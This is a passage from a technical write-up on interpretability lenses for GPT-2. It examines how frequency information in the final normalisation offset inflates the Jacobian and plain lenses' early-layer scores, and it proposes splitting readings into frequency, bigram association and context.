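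These models are very small by current standards (124 and 355 million parameters). The replication first estimated J_ℓ from only 30 sequences, but using 150 made little difference. The code passed two checks. It reproduced the plain lens exactly when J_ℓ was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network.

The choice of measure matters more. Bigram content improves any lens's score at ranking the model's next token, because the most likely continuation of the current token is often the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens agrees least with Sonnet 4.5's next-token predictions through most of the network, and they don't regard this as a fault, so a worse score on that measure is compatible with their claims. The replication's other test is harder to dismiss because it includes later tokens, which are part of what the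 Jacobian lens is supposed to capture. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the lens was also about 8 to 9 nats worse at predicting each of the next five tokens.

The replication also shows how much token frequency can contribute to an early rank. Both lenses end with GPT-2's final normalisation, whose learned offset β adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, given by W_U β. These amounts correlated at 0.656 with the log of token frequency, so GPT-2 seems to store part of the frequency term in this offset. Subtracting them changed the median ranks at layer 0 as follows.

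| Lens | With the offset | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian | 2,759 | 40,992 |

Much of the plain lens's success at layer 0 therefore came from scores that are the same at every position. The rest of its reading still favours the right tokens, since a median rank of 910 is far better than the roughly 25,000 expected by chance in GPT-2's vocabulary. This could come from bigram statistics, context or frequency information stored elsewhere. Without the offset, the Jacobian lens does worse than chance, so the rest of its reading must push the right tokens down the ranking. The model's top token is often a common one, so this is a hard test for any reading without the frequency term.

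In another trial, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of the 11 layers when only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ were kept. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. A lens can get a good median rank by ranking common tokens highly whatever the prompt.

### Separating frequency, bigrams and context

Subtracting W_U β removes only the frequency information in the offset. The stream can contain more, and in a tuned lens b_ℓ adds its own. A more complete correction uses two averages. One is a token's mean logit over all positions in a large text sample, and the other is the mean at a particular current token, which the previous section used as a token-only baseline. Together they split a reading into three parts:

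reading = overall mean + (mean at the current token − overall mean) + (reading − mean at the current token)

The first part reflects frequency, the second association with the current token, and the third context. For the invented beach sentence ending in "hot", the split might look like this.

| Next token | Reading | Frequency | Association with "hot" | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
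| "dog" | 6.0 | −1.0 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| "sun" | 4.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 |

"The" scores higher than "sun" only because it is common everywhere, while "dog" scores highest because of its association with "hot". Correlating the association column with corpus PMI, as in the previous section, would show whether that association reflects bigram statistics.

Applying the same split before the first layer separates what a lens adds from what the model's layers have done. At that point the stream contains no context, and no layer has run. If the association scores match corpus PMI much better under a tuned lens than under the plain one, the learned map has supplied the difference, either by using information latent in the embeddings or by learning it from the model's output. Anyone who reports a tuned reading after layer 1 or 2 can therefore train one more map on the embeddings and show both readings.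 Only the improvement over the embedding reading can be due to the layers, and only the part of that improvement that changes with the earlier text can be due to context.
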